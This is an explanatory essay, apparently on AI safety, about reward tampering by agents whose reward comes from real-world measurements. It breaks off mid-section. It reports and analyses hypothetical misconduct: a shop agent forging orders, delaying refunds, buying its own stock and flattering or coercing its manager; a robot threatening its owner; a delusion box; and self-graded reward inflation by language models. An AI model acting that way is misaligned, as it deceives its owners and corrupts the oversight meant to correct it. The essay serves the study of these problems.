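# Reward tampering when an agent can influence its own measurements

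## How an agent's reward is measured, in a sandbox and in the world

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a numerical score for the result, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to turn language models into agents, which are programs that work through a task over many steps by running commands, browsing websites or sending messages.

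An agent tampers with its reward when it raises the reward by improperly influencing the process that produces it. In 2018 this was mostly a theoretical worry. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) called the known examples "somewhat contrived". Its own example was a bug in the video game Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and so in theory write in a higher score. The case for taking tampering more seriously now is that developers have started to reward agents based on real-world measurements, such as sales figures or customer reports. These come from the same world the agent works in, so it may be able to change a sales figure without making a sale.

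### From reward to behaviour

The model under training is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what has happened so far. A language model's actions are stretches of text, some of which are commands that software carries out. After each attempt at a task, called an *episode*, a *grader* turns the result into a number, the *reward*. A grader can be a program, a second model, a person or a business metric.

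Much of the current training of agents works by comparing attempts. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, a paper on agents that make phone calls for people, describe the usual scheme. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the *advantage* of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a policy tries four times to repair a bug and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The training program then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In simplified form:

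θ′ = θ + α Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here θ is the old parameters, θ′ is the new ones, α is a small step size, Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and π(τᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to the text it produced in that attempt. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of parameter change that makes that text more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the parameters.

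The formula does not account for how an attempt earned its reward, so every command in the successful attempt becomes more probable, including commands that did not help. If the policy had received its reward of 1 by disabling the check and leaving the bug in place, the update would have reinforced that just as strongly.

Li and Shi measured how much harmful behavior an outcome score can miss. They trained a small model on command-line tasks and had a program flag harmful commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database, as violations. The model committed 3.71 violations per episode when rewarded only for the outcome, and 0.66 when also penalized for each violation. Task success was low and statistically indistinguishable between the two (12% and 10%), so the outcome score reflected almost none of the difference in violations.

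### A coding task in a sandbox

Training against rewards that a program can check became a standard stage in building language models in 2025, according to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's review of that year, quoted in Willison (2025). Programming suits this kind of training well. Karpathy gives the example of unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should, in a later passage quoted in Willison (2026). The tests either pass or fail, whereas writing is much harder to judge.

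*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system for measuring an agent's reward in a sandbox. Each task consists of a written problem, a code repository with a fault in it, and a program that checks the repair. For every attempt, the system starts a fresh container, a sealed-off environment that holds the repository and the tools the agent needs. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands there for about 14 minutes on average. The system restricts the agent's network access and hides the repository's history, which may contain the answer. It also withholds the tests that decide the score until the agent has finished. It then reverses any edits to test files, adds the tests and runs them.

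In *SWE-Master* (2026), which presents a similar system, the reward is 1 if the repair passes all the tests, both those that failed before the repair and those that already passed, and 0 otherwise. The next attempt begins in a new container, whatever happened in the last one. With this kind of training, Du and colleagues raised the share of problems one model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, from 64.0% to 70.4%.

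This is a *sandboxed task*, which runs in a closed, resettable computer environment and whose designers intend to keep the grader out of the policy's reach. This arrangement follows an assumption in the field's standard textbook. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Under this assumption, the agent may know exactly how the reward works but cannot control it.

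Engineers have to make that assumption true. Du and colleagues added their defences after seeing agents take shortcuts to the reward, and they treat the learning signal as no more trustworthy than the sandbox and checking program behind it.

### Why developers want rewards from the world

Many useful tasks have no test suite. Leike and colleagues gave the example of running a business, which has no ready-made reward function. Developers can ask people to rate the agent's work, but Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that ratings will hold the best agents back. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action, such as a health assistant's advice or the design of an experiment, before anyone has seen its results. An agent that learns from such ratings gets no credit for strategies the raters fail to appreciate, so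 the raters' understanding limits how well it can perform.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment itself. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, a health assistant from heart rate, sleep and activity, and an agent searching for stronger materials from measurements of tensile strength. They also list profit, sales, visits, likes and energy consumption. People's reports count too, if they describe consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton expect this to serve users better than an expert's opinion of the recipe. As a safeguard, they propose a reward that users can adjust as the agent learns.

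Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the two founders. Some commercial training already uses feedback from outside the sandbox. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on how its users respond.

The argument against prejudgement is good wherever an agent might outperform its raters. But it is about where a signal comes from, and a signal from the world can still be easy to falsify. An agent rewarded for profit or learning receives a number from a record, and that number is grounded only as long as the record matches what happened.

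### An online shop with a dashboard

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of an online shop that sells kitchenware. The agent writes product pages, sets prices, issues discount codes, buys stock and advertising from a budget, answers customers, enters orders that arrive by email and processes refunds. After 30 days, the training system reads net sales (payments for orders minus refunds) from the shop's dashboard and uses that figure as the reward. If the shop received 400 orders at $50 each and the agent refunded 30 of them, the dashboard shows $18,500.

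Net sales here is a *real-world outcome metric*, a reward that comes from records of what happened outside the training system. The owners care about the events behind it: customers buying goods and being content to keep them. A reward that followed those events exactly would be the *intended reward*. The $18,500 is the *observed reward*, the number the agent receives. A record and a report connect the events to the reward, and the sandbox and the real world differ in who can alter each one.

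| Link | Coding task | Shop | Who can touch it in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent repairs the fault | A customer buys a pan and keeps it | The customer; the agent, through prices, product pages and service |
| Record | Results of the hidden tests | Entries for orders, payments and refunds | The customer at checkout; staff; the payment company; the agent, when it enters orders or processes refunds |
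| Report | Pass or fail | Net sales on the dashboard | Whoever maintains the dashboard; the agent, if its account can change the settings |
| Reward | 1 or 0 | The dashboard figure on day 30 | The developers who run the training |

The agent's job is to influence the event, and it needs access to the records because running a shop involves entering orders and processing refunds. The same access lets it enter an order that no customer placed, or leave a refund request waiting until day 31. It could also spend part of its budget on the shop's own goods through a second account. The payment company would then have a genuine record of a payment that came from no real customer. The shop's reward is therefore an *embedded measurement*, meaning that its instruments, records or reporters are part of the world that the agent can act on. Only the final step, in which the training system reads the figure,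 is as far from the agent's reach as the hidden tests in the coding task.

The shop also cannot be reset. In Sutton and Barto's account, each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended. The shop's second month starts with the stock, reviews and order records left from the first, including the false entries. Li and Shi make a related point about phone calls, which nobody can replay like a step in a simulator. Without a reset, it is also harder to compare several attempts at the same task. The developers cannot run the same March four times, so they would need several similar shops or an estimate of what an ordinary month would have brought.

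In the closest research to this set-up, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), an agent buys stock for a simulated fresh-produce wholesaler for 90 days. The agent learns about the business only through its records and suppliers' offers, and the grader scores it once, at the end, on the change in the value of the business. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model on profit, giving it a reward of 1 whenever an attempt made more profit than an earlier run from the same starting point. On a business that was not in its training, the model made about $1,489 more per quarter than its untrained version, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain is uncertain.

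Even accurate records are incomplete in this simulation. When a shelf is empty, the sales log doesn't record the customer who would have bought something, so an agent that reads only the log will underestimate demand. The grader has better information because the simulator computes the whole course of the business. It deducts the value of stock that will spoil before anyone buys it and of customers lost through short deliveries, which prevents some tricks at the end of the quarter. The agent has tools for reading records, ordering stock, protecting customers against shortfalls and keeping notes, but no tool for editing a sale. The researchers can also rerun the simulation from any morning. The agent thus pursues a business outcome that the simulator computes directly, whereas the owners of a live shop would have to reconstruct it from records.

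### The argument in five premises

The claim that real-world metrics make tampering a practical option depends on five premises. The first two match a general test in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). Under this test, an agent has an instrumental goal (a goal it has as a means to reward) to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. The other three premises concern whether training would produce tampering in practice and how large the consequences would be if it did.

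1. The agent can reach the measurement: its actions can change at least one link between the event and the reward, other than by doing the task.
   Objection: developers can take the figure from a source that the agent cannot touch, such as an outside auditor.

2. Tampering raises the observed reward.
   Objection: designers can build a reward that does not rise when the agent interferes with the measurement.

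3. Training finds the tampering: some attempt tampers, scores better than the attempts beside it, and becomes more probable through the update.
   Objection: training can reinforce only what the policy actually tries, and episodes of 30 days allow few tries.

4. Tampering still pays after detection: with its costs and the risk of discovery counted in, it earns more than honest work.
   Objection: bank reconciliations and complaints expose false sales, and a penalty can outweigh the gain.

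5. What the policy learns generalises, so that a model that has learned to falsify one measure also misbehaves elsewhere.
   Objection: the policy may learn only a narrow trick that works on one shop's software.

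## What counts as tampering, and what is only gaming or ordinary influence

Premise 1 is that the shop agent can change its measurement by some means other than doing the task. This assumes a distinction between doing the task and interfering with the measurement. Rewriting a confusing product page is clearly doing the task, and entering an order nobody placed is clearly interfering with the measurement, but a discount or a slow refund is harder to classify.

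The distinction affects what developers can do about a bad result. Leike and colleagues use *reward hacking* as the umbrella term for ways an agent gets more reward than its designers intended, and they divide it into gaming and tampering. An agent *games* its reward by exploiting a mistake in what the designers chose to reward, and they can in principle correct that mistake with a better reward function. A better function may not stop an agent that *tampers*, because the agent can bypass or change that function too. Switching from net sales to profit won't help the shop's owners if the agent can write false entries in the ledger used to calculate both. Evidence about gaming is only indirect evidence about tampering, and vice versa. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews one study of each under the heading of reward hacking, and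 warns that the two studies concern related but distinct phenomena.

### The rule, the feedback and the record

The most precise definitions come from Everitt and colleagues. In simplified notation, the observed reward is

R = F(M(S))

where S is what actually happened, M is the way events become information, and F is the rule that turns the information into a number. In the shop, S is the month's real trade. M covers the checkout, the order forms and the work of whoever enters refunds, and F is payments minus refunds. The intended reward is F\*(S), where F\* is the rule the designers would want if they could apply it directly to events. An agent can raise R by changing S, M or F.

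*Reward-function tampering* changes F. Designers rely on certain conditions, such as the agent not editing the program, to make the implemented rule match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the rule by breaking one of those conditions. Some writers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains and forgot to eat.

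Many reward functions are trained on people's feedback. An agent that interferes with this training commits *feedback tampering*, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a form of reward-function tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a manufacturer sends an agent wireless updates, and the agent writes its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

Their worked example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start out reversed, so the program rewards rocks. If the agent passes a square that represents the user, the user corrects the settings. If it steps on either of two other squares, it flips a setting. The designers require that the agent not avoid the user or touch the settings. An agent that maximises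 observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. Under the designers' conditions, walking around the user to preserve an error that increases its reward is tampering, even though the agent has not changed the settings.

*Input tampering* changes M but not F. Some changes in M are harmless, since a robot's camera image changes whenever the robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the task and the observation "beyond its intended range of variation". Roughly, they define this relation by how the information would change if some feature of the task changed. In the shop example, the test is whether the figure would have been different if the customer had not bought the pan. An invented order raises the figure without any customer. In Everitt and colleagues' second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to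 what it sees. It fills its view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the reward for diamonds that aren't there.

Everitt and colleagues exclude *gaming* from tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false information makes the reward function give the wrong reward. The narrower use, which is clearer, reserves the word for cases where the measurement works as the designers meant but they chose the wrong thing to measure. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, cite an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the agent to win the race, but it went round in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points, and the game counted every point correctly.

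### Why the designers' intentions are part of the definition

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from this description alone. In the grid, it includes the effect of stepping on the squares that flip the settings, but not whether the designers put those squares there for the agent to use. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designers expected to hold, or, for input tampering, how much variation the designers would accept.

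A log of the shop's computer activity isn't always enough to identify tampering. Suppose the owners ask the agent to test a new checkout by placing ten dummy orders. It runs the same commands as an agent that forges ten sales, and the order book looks the same afterwards. The test is legitimate only because the owners asked for it.

The same behavior can therefore be classified in different ways. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter described a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to have reached its destination. They classified this as a misspecified observation function, which is a design error. The later paper by Everitt and colleagues lists the same car under input tampering. Both classifications are reasonable, since the receiver had the fault from the start and the car exploited it to break the link between its position and the receiver's reading.

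Developers can settle some cases in advance by writing down rules, for instance that staff purchases do not count as sales and that refunds go out within three days. If they never considered a question, they may not have intended anything either way, and they will have to decide afterward what should have been allowed.

### Sorting the shop agent's actions

The shop agent's reward is based on net sales, which were $18,500 on day 30. Suppose the owners also add a bonus that depends on a monthly report by the shop's manager.

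| Action | What changes | Classification | Where people could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer photographs and accurate descriptions | The task: more customers buy | Legitimate | Very little |
| A discount on day 28 that draws sales from the next month | The task: real sales, made earlier | Gaming, if the owners care about later months | Owners who need cash now may want this |
| Adverts that exaggerate what a pan can do | The task: real payments by misled customers | Gaming, and unfair to the customers | Whether the owners meant to count such sales |
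| Buying the shop's own stock through a linked account | The record: a real payment with no real customer | Input tampering | Purchases by staff and relatives |
| Holding refund requests until day 31 | The record: refunds fall outside the period | Input tampering | How long a delay is normal |
| Adding false orders to the dashboard's data | The record | Input tampering | Very little |
| Setting the dashboard to ignore refunds | The rule | Reward-function tampering | Repairs to a real error in the formula |
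| Pressing the manager for a good report | The record, or the feedback that trains the rule | Anything from legitimate to tampering | Almost everywhere between an honest summary and a threat |

The discount can hurt the shop without falsifying any records. Suppose that 40 customers who would have paid $50 next week pay $45 on day 28 instead. The dashboard total rises by $1,800 to $20,300, but the next month loses $2,000, so the shop is $200 worse off over the two months. The mistake is in the reward, which stops at day 30, and the owners could correct it by measuring a longer period.

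By contrast, purchases through the linked account make the sales record misleading, even though each payment is real. The agent spends $1,000 of its advertising budget on 20 pans at $50 each. Net sales rise to $19,500 because the figure does not subtract what the agent spends. The company has paid itself for its own stock and probably lost a card fee on each order. The record misleads the owners because they take a payment as a sign that a customer wanted a pan. A link between buyer and seller doesn't prove tampering, though, since most shops would record an ordinary sale if the manager bought a pan to use at home.

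Late refunds show why the definition refers to a range. Suppose the agent holds 20 of the original month's 30 refunds until day 31, so the dashboard again shows $19,500. If the shop normally takes one to five days to process a refund, a request that arrives on day 29 may properly go into the next month. Holding a request from day 12 until day 31 is outside that range, but holding one from day 27 is within it, even if the agent delayed it on purpose. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by what happens to the relation, not by the agent's reasons. Under their definition the delay from day 27 is not tampering, though people who think motive matters will disagree.

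The adverts are the hardest of the sales methods to classify. If the owners care about contented customers and treat payments as evidence of contentment, an exaggerated advert weakens that evidence and could, strictly by the definition, be input tampering. The argument for calling it gaming is that customers did choose to buy, the records of their payments are accurate, and a better measure, such as one that includes later returns and repeat orders, would expose the problem. The answer changes if the reward comes from a customer survey, because the advert would then have misled the people who make the report.

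Suppose the dashboard misses orders paid by bank transfer and the agent corrects the formula. Its reward goes up, and the new figure is closer to what the owners intended. But if the owners required the agent to leave the formula alone, the repair is tampering by the strict definition. Similarly, an agent in the grid that stepped on the squares to correct the settings would have broken the designers' conditions. Such a strict rule is practical because an owner who finds that the agent has edited the formula has to check every edit, including the honest ones. The agent can avoid this problem by reporting the error instead of correcting it.

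### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent with complete control over its own inputs. The paper defines a *delusion box* as any mechanism that lets an agent alter information from the world before receiving it. At each step, the world produces an observation, the box runs a program on it, and the agent receives the result. The program initially passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program.

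Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. The first maximises reward, which reaches it as part of its observation, on a scale from 0 to 1. It programs the box to return 1 every time. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P, because it yields 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes a full reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

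P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.5, it has to be about 67% confident. Two of the other agents, one that seeks a fixed goal and one that tries to predict its observations, also use the box. The fourth, which seeks knowledge of its environment, does not use the box consistently, because invented observations would not help it learn about the world outside the box.

All three agents that use the box are tampering, but the type of tampering depends on where the reward rule sits. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that builds the box around itself and its reward function, and so controls everything the function receives. This is input tampering, and it fits the goal-seeking agent, which has a built-in test of whether it has reached its goal and feeds that test false observations. In Ring and Orseau's own version, the reward-maximising agent receives a number from the world that the rule has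 already calculated from true information, and the box overwrites that number. This fits reward-function tampering better, because Everitt and colleagues include interference with the rule's output in that category. In the shop, the agent could tamper with the input by entering false orders for the dashboard to add up, or with the output by altering the net sales figure on its way from the dashboard to the training system.

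Ring and Orseau also note that the reward-maximising agent can still observe the world accurately, because it can replace the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see what is happening. A shop agent could similarly keep an accurate private list of orders for planning its stock while the dashboard showed different figures. An agent's doing the rest of its job well is therefore poor evidence that the figures are accurate.

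### The vault and the deceived camera

In the delusion box, the agent alters incoming information. An agent can also arrange the world so that a working instrument gives the wrong impression. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that operates a vault built to protect a diamond. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they choose plans for which the system predicts good-looking camera footage. Some of these plans may keep the diamond safe, but others may interfere with the camera, or let the diamond go and leave a fake in its place.

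Interfering with the camera is clearly input tampering. The fake is less obvious because the camera works correctly and shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent holds a picture up to a camera. They focus on the relation between the observation and the features relevant to the task, and here the relevant feature is the location of the original diamond. A fake breaks that relation as thoroughly as a cut cable does, so it counts as input tampering. The same reasoning applies to the linked-account purchase in the shop, where the payment is genuine just as the camera is working.

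When nobody has written down an intended range, Christiano and colleagues' discussion suggests another way to decide, which is to ask why the record looks as it does. They imagine footage of people who seem safe and happy. In the expected history, the AI system met people's needs, they lived normally, and working sensors recorded them. In other histories, the same footage looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way, by supplying it from somewhere other than the camera, pointing the camera at a moving picture, or filming actors trained to look happy.

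The expected history of a sale begins with a customer who wants a pan and ends with an entry in the order book. The linked account replaces the customer, and a false entry replaces the whole history. New checkout software changes how the shop records a sale but not why the sale appears. The test classifies these cases correctly without a list of forbidden actions.

It is less useful for the exaggerated advert, where the customer wanted a pan, paid for it and appears correctly in the records. Any fault lies in why the customer wanted it, and sellers often persuade customers to want things. The manager's report raises the same problem more directly, because the belief the agent influences is itself the measurement.

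### When the measurement is a person's report

The agent has to talk to the manager, who needs to know about orders and complaints. Cutting off all influence would make the report less accurate, so the task is to separate proper from improper influence.

Everitt and Hutter give several extreme examples of improper influence. In one, an owner rewards a household robot using a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signals over an encrypted channel. The robot seizes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one each time it receives less than the maximum reward. The remote control and the channel still work correctly, but the rewards now reflect the owner's fear of losing the records. In other examples, an agent inserts stories about its achievements into its supervisor's news feed or implants false memories of its good work in the supervisor's mind.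 Either act is input tampering if the supervisor's report feeds directly into the reward, and feedback tampering if developers use such reports to train a reward model.

Asking a leading question is a milder example, closer to the boundary. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor which to make, in words that almost guarantee the answer "paper clips". Everitt and Hutter class the result as misleading data, not corrupted data. The supervisor answered freely, and a better learning system would have discounted the answer because the question was leading.

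*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for the cases in between. *Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion* gives relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goals and leaves the person free to reflect. *Manipulation* deliberately gets around or weakens the person's ability to reason, and *deception* is manipulation that causes false beliefs. The paper treats *coercion*, which forcibly restricts someone's options, as separate.

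These definitions make many of the shop agent's messages easy to classify. A full list of the month's orders and complaints informs the manager. An argument that a courier's delays caused most of the complaints is rational persuasion if the agent believes it and shows the evidence. An invented thank-you letter from a customer is deception, and a threat to ignore customers until the manager's reports improve is coercion. The case is harder if the agent sends only true and favourable facts, with a compliment, an hour before the report is due. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the agent was trying to get around the manager's reasoning, which the message alone may not show.

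Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how hard it is to replace this judgement with a measurement. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India formed views on questions of public policy, finance or health. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal. The researchers had told the model either to use manipulative techniques or simply to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards that were also one-sided, so selective information was part of the baseline. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A change of mind could come from honest argument as well as from manipulation, so the researchers called their measure of it "persuasive efficacy". In the shop, a count of suspicious phrases in the agent's messages would therefore be a poor guide to whether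 it had swayed the manager, and nobody could tell from a jump in the manager's rating how the agent had achieved it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four signs of manipulation that recur in the literature: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive is little help here, because an agent whose reward depends on the manager's report always gains from a good one, whether or not it earned it. Intent is not much better, because the paper defines it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and an honest agent also plans how to explain its work.

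Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of an attempt to influence them, fits the timed compliment well. But investigators would struggle to establish it by asking the manager. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may not understand what a system is doing, and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. To establish harm, investigators would have to compare the manager's beliefs with what the manager would otherwise have believed, and beliefs often change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues also give the example of making organ donation the default on a form, which greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would call it harmful because it bypasses deliberation. They found no consensus definition of manipulation, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that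 definitions of even the broader term, persuasion, still vary.

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to influence one another, annotators label real conversations by answering separate questions about threats and about advocacy that goes beyond neutral presentation. Saying "thank you" does not count as persuasion, but praise does when the compliment, rather than any argument about the proposal, pushes the other agent towards approval. A developer could apply the same rule to messages sent to the manager. It would identify flattery, but it could not be used to judge whether a selection of true facts is fair, because such a selection is an argument about the work.

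Christiano and colleagues have a tentative idea for this last kind of case. They imagine someone who watches a skilfully chosen ten-second advert and years later decides to devote their time to making paper clips. The person's reasoning never looks wrong. But they could have seen many other adverts that seemed just as acceptable beforehand, and after nearly all of those they would have thought the paper-clip outcome a bad one. A conclusion that depends on one carefully chosen message is therefore suspect. In the shop example, the test would compare the many accurate summaries the agent might have sent. If nearly all would have led the manager to give six out of ten, and the one it sent led to a nine, the choice of summary probably accounts for the difference.

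They discuss a weakness in the test. If people could reason properly only in one particular atmosphere, their conclusions there would also look unusual compared with those they reached in all the others. Similarly, a single exceptionally clear summary might raise the manager's rating because it was the first to explain the work properly. Developers also have only one manager and cannot observe the alternative months, so they would need a model to predict what the manager would have written.

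Developers can still forbid threats, bribes and false statements, since few people would defend these as ways of informing a manager. But two careful developers could read the same messages containing flattery or selective facts and count different numbers of tampering incidents.

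## Why an embedded measurement gives a reason to tamper

People who disagree about whether flattery is tampering can still agree that inventing an order is. Whether an agent has a reason to invent one depends on how its actions affect its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the issue informally with the example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. The paper treats rewards that come from a person as particularly concerning, since an agent might gain by coercing or harming that person. Everitt and colleagues later defined the problem precisely enough to check for it by following arrows on a diagram.

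### How to read a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Each node stands for a variable. A square is a decision the agent makes, a diamond is a quantity the agent maximises, and a circle is anything else. A solid arrow means one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent can see when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so nothing in the diagram can cause itself.

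The drawing gives only the structure of the problem. A full description also needs, for each circle and diamond, the probability of each value given the values of the nodes that point to it. The agent's policy chooses the value of each square, using only the values of the nodes whose dotted arrows point to that square. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

One day in the online shop needs five nodes.

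| Node | Shape | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Square | What the agent does today |
| S₂ | Circle | What customers really bought and kept |
| Θ₂ | Circle | How the shop's records turn real sales into a figure, including any false entries |
| O₂ | Circle | Net sales on the dashboard |
| R₂ | Diamond | The reward |

The dashboard figure depends on both the real sales and the state of the records. Everitt and colleagues write this as

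Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

and the reward rule then computes Rₜ from Oₜ. Two routes lead from the agent's action to its reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂. The agent improves a product page, customers buy more pans, the dashboard figure rises and so does the reward.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂. The agent enters orders that nobody placed, the dashboard figure rises and so does the reward.

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Both S₂ and Θ₂ lie on such a path. The two paths merge at O₂, before the reward rule applies, so the agent gets the same reward for $50 from a false entry as for $50 from a customer.

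### Cutting the arrow and restoring it

Suppose the measurement is perfectly isolated, as the designers of the coding task intend. The agent's actions then don't affect Θ₂, so the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ disappears. A faulty test would still produce a wrong score, but the agent can no longer cause the fault, so influencing Θ₂ cannot be a means to reward, whatever numbers go into the diagram. The agent can still game the measurement through S₂ by writing code that passes a badly chosen test.

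In the shop, nobody can delete the arrow without taking away the agent's job, because the agent has to enter orders and process refunds. An embedded measurement gives a reason to tamper in this sense, even if the reward rule is the same in both cases and the shop's owners chose a sensible thing to measure.

Perfect isolation is also an idealisation. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents improve, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. If it does, the designers' causal diagram was wrong from the start to omit an arrow from the agent's actions to the reward process.

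Isolating an agent can stop it from tampering, but the agent would still benefit from tampering if it could. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defined an agent as having an *intervention incentive* on a quantity if it could expect more reward when free to set that quantity as well as its own decision. By this definition, even a perfectly sandboxed coding agent has an intervention incentive on the hidden tests, since it would score higher if it could choose them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey et al., 2020) concluded that criteria from earlier work overstated the incentives that shape a policy. It used a narrower criterion that covers only what an agent has an incentive to control *with its decision*, which excludes anything the agent can't affect. Developers need both ideas. The narrower one describes the sandbox as designed, and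 the broader one explains why a single hole in it matters, since the agent already stood to gain from changing the tests before the hole opened.

### What an arrow cannot prove

As Everitt and colleagues state, a missing path proves that there is no incentive, but there may be no incentive even when a path exists. An arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another, but under the actual probabilities it may not depend on it at all.

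Let Θ be the number of false $50 orders in the shop's records. If the dashboard simply adds up the order book, then

O = S + 50Θ

and every false order raises the reward by $50. If the dashboard counts only orders that match a payment at the bank, then O = S whatever the agent types into the order book. A cautious analyst might still draw an arrow from Θ to O, but typing in false orders would earn nothing. (The agent could still buy the shop's own stock through a linked account, which does produce a payment.) The 2019 paper proved the general version: a path to the reward exists exactly when *some* choice of probabilities would create an intervention incentive. For this reason Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs.

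*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines the incentive to tamper by comparing payoffs when rewards depend on observations rather than on the true state of the world. In its model, the probability of each observation depends on both the state and the agent's action, so an action may change what the reward rule receives without changing the state. The paper derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement earns strictly more reward than working on the task. For example, if an action carries no penalty and always produces the highest possible reading, honest work can at best match it, and will earn less if it sometimes falls short. The paper also reports that language models inflated the grades they gave themselves when those grades set their reward. The self-evaluation process was the same in every condition, which suggests that control of the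 reward was a cause of the inflation.

The diagram can also be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from data alone. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that assign the same probabilities under every policy but differ on what the agent has an incentive to control. Only the diagram that matches the real causal structure gives the right answer. The shop's owners could have years of records in which the dashboard matched the bank and still not know whether the agent could make the two differ. They would have to find out what the agent's account can change.

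### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues' second grid, which has fake diamonds, shows how the payoffs can favour tampering. The agent and the reward rule share a camera that shows only the four squares above and to the right of the agent. The reward at each step depends on how many diamonds appeared in the camera's latest view of the goal area.

Two squares elsewhere in the grid alter the camera's picture. Each time the agent steps on the first, a fake diamond appears in one of the four visible squares. The second adds fake rocks in the same way. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. A fifth fake clears them all. The agent earns the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward rule always counts the diamonds in the picture correctly, but the picture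 no longer shows the floor.

In the honest solution, the agent takes one step up and then pushes the grid's diamond right until the diamond reaches the goal. Taping up four pictures takes longer, so it yields more total reward only if the episode is long enough. Suppose the honest agent takes 3 steps to finish and then earns 1 per step, while the tampering agent takes 12 steps to arrange the pictures and then earns 4 per step. In an episode of m steps, the honest agent earns m − 3 and the tampering agent earns 4(m − 12), so their totals are equal at 15 steps. In a 10-step episode, the honest agent earns 7 and the tampering agent earns nothing because it has not finished taping. In a 50-step episode, the honest agent earns 47 and the tampering agent earns 152.

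The path from action to Θ to observation to reward is the same in the short and long episodes. Only the numbers differ, so the diagram alone cannot show whether the agent has a reason to tamper.

### When the agent knows more than the dashboard

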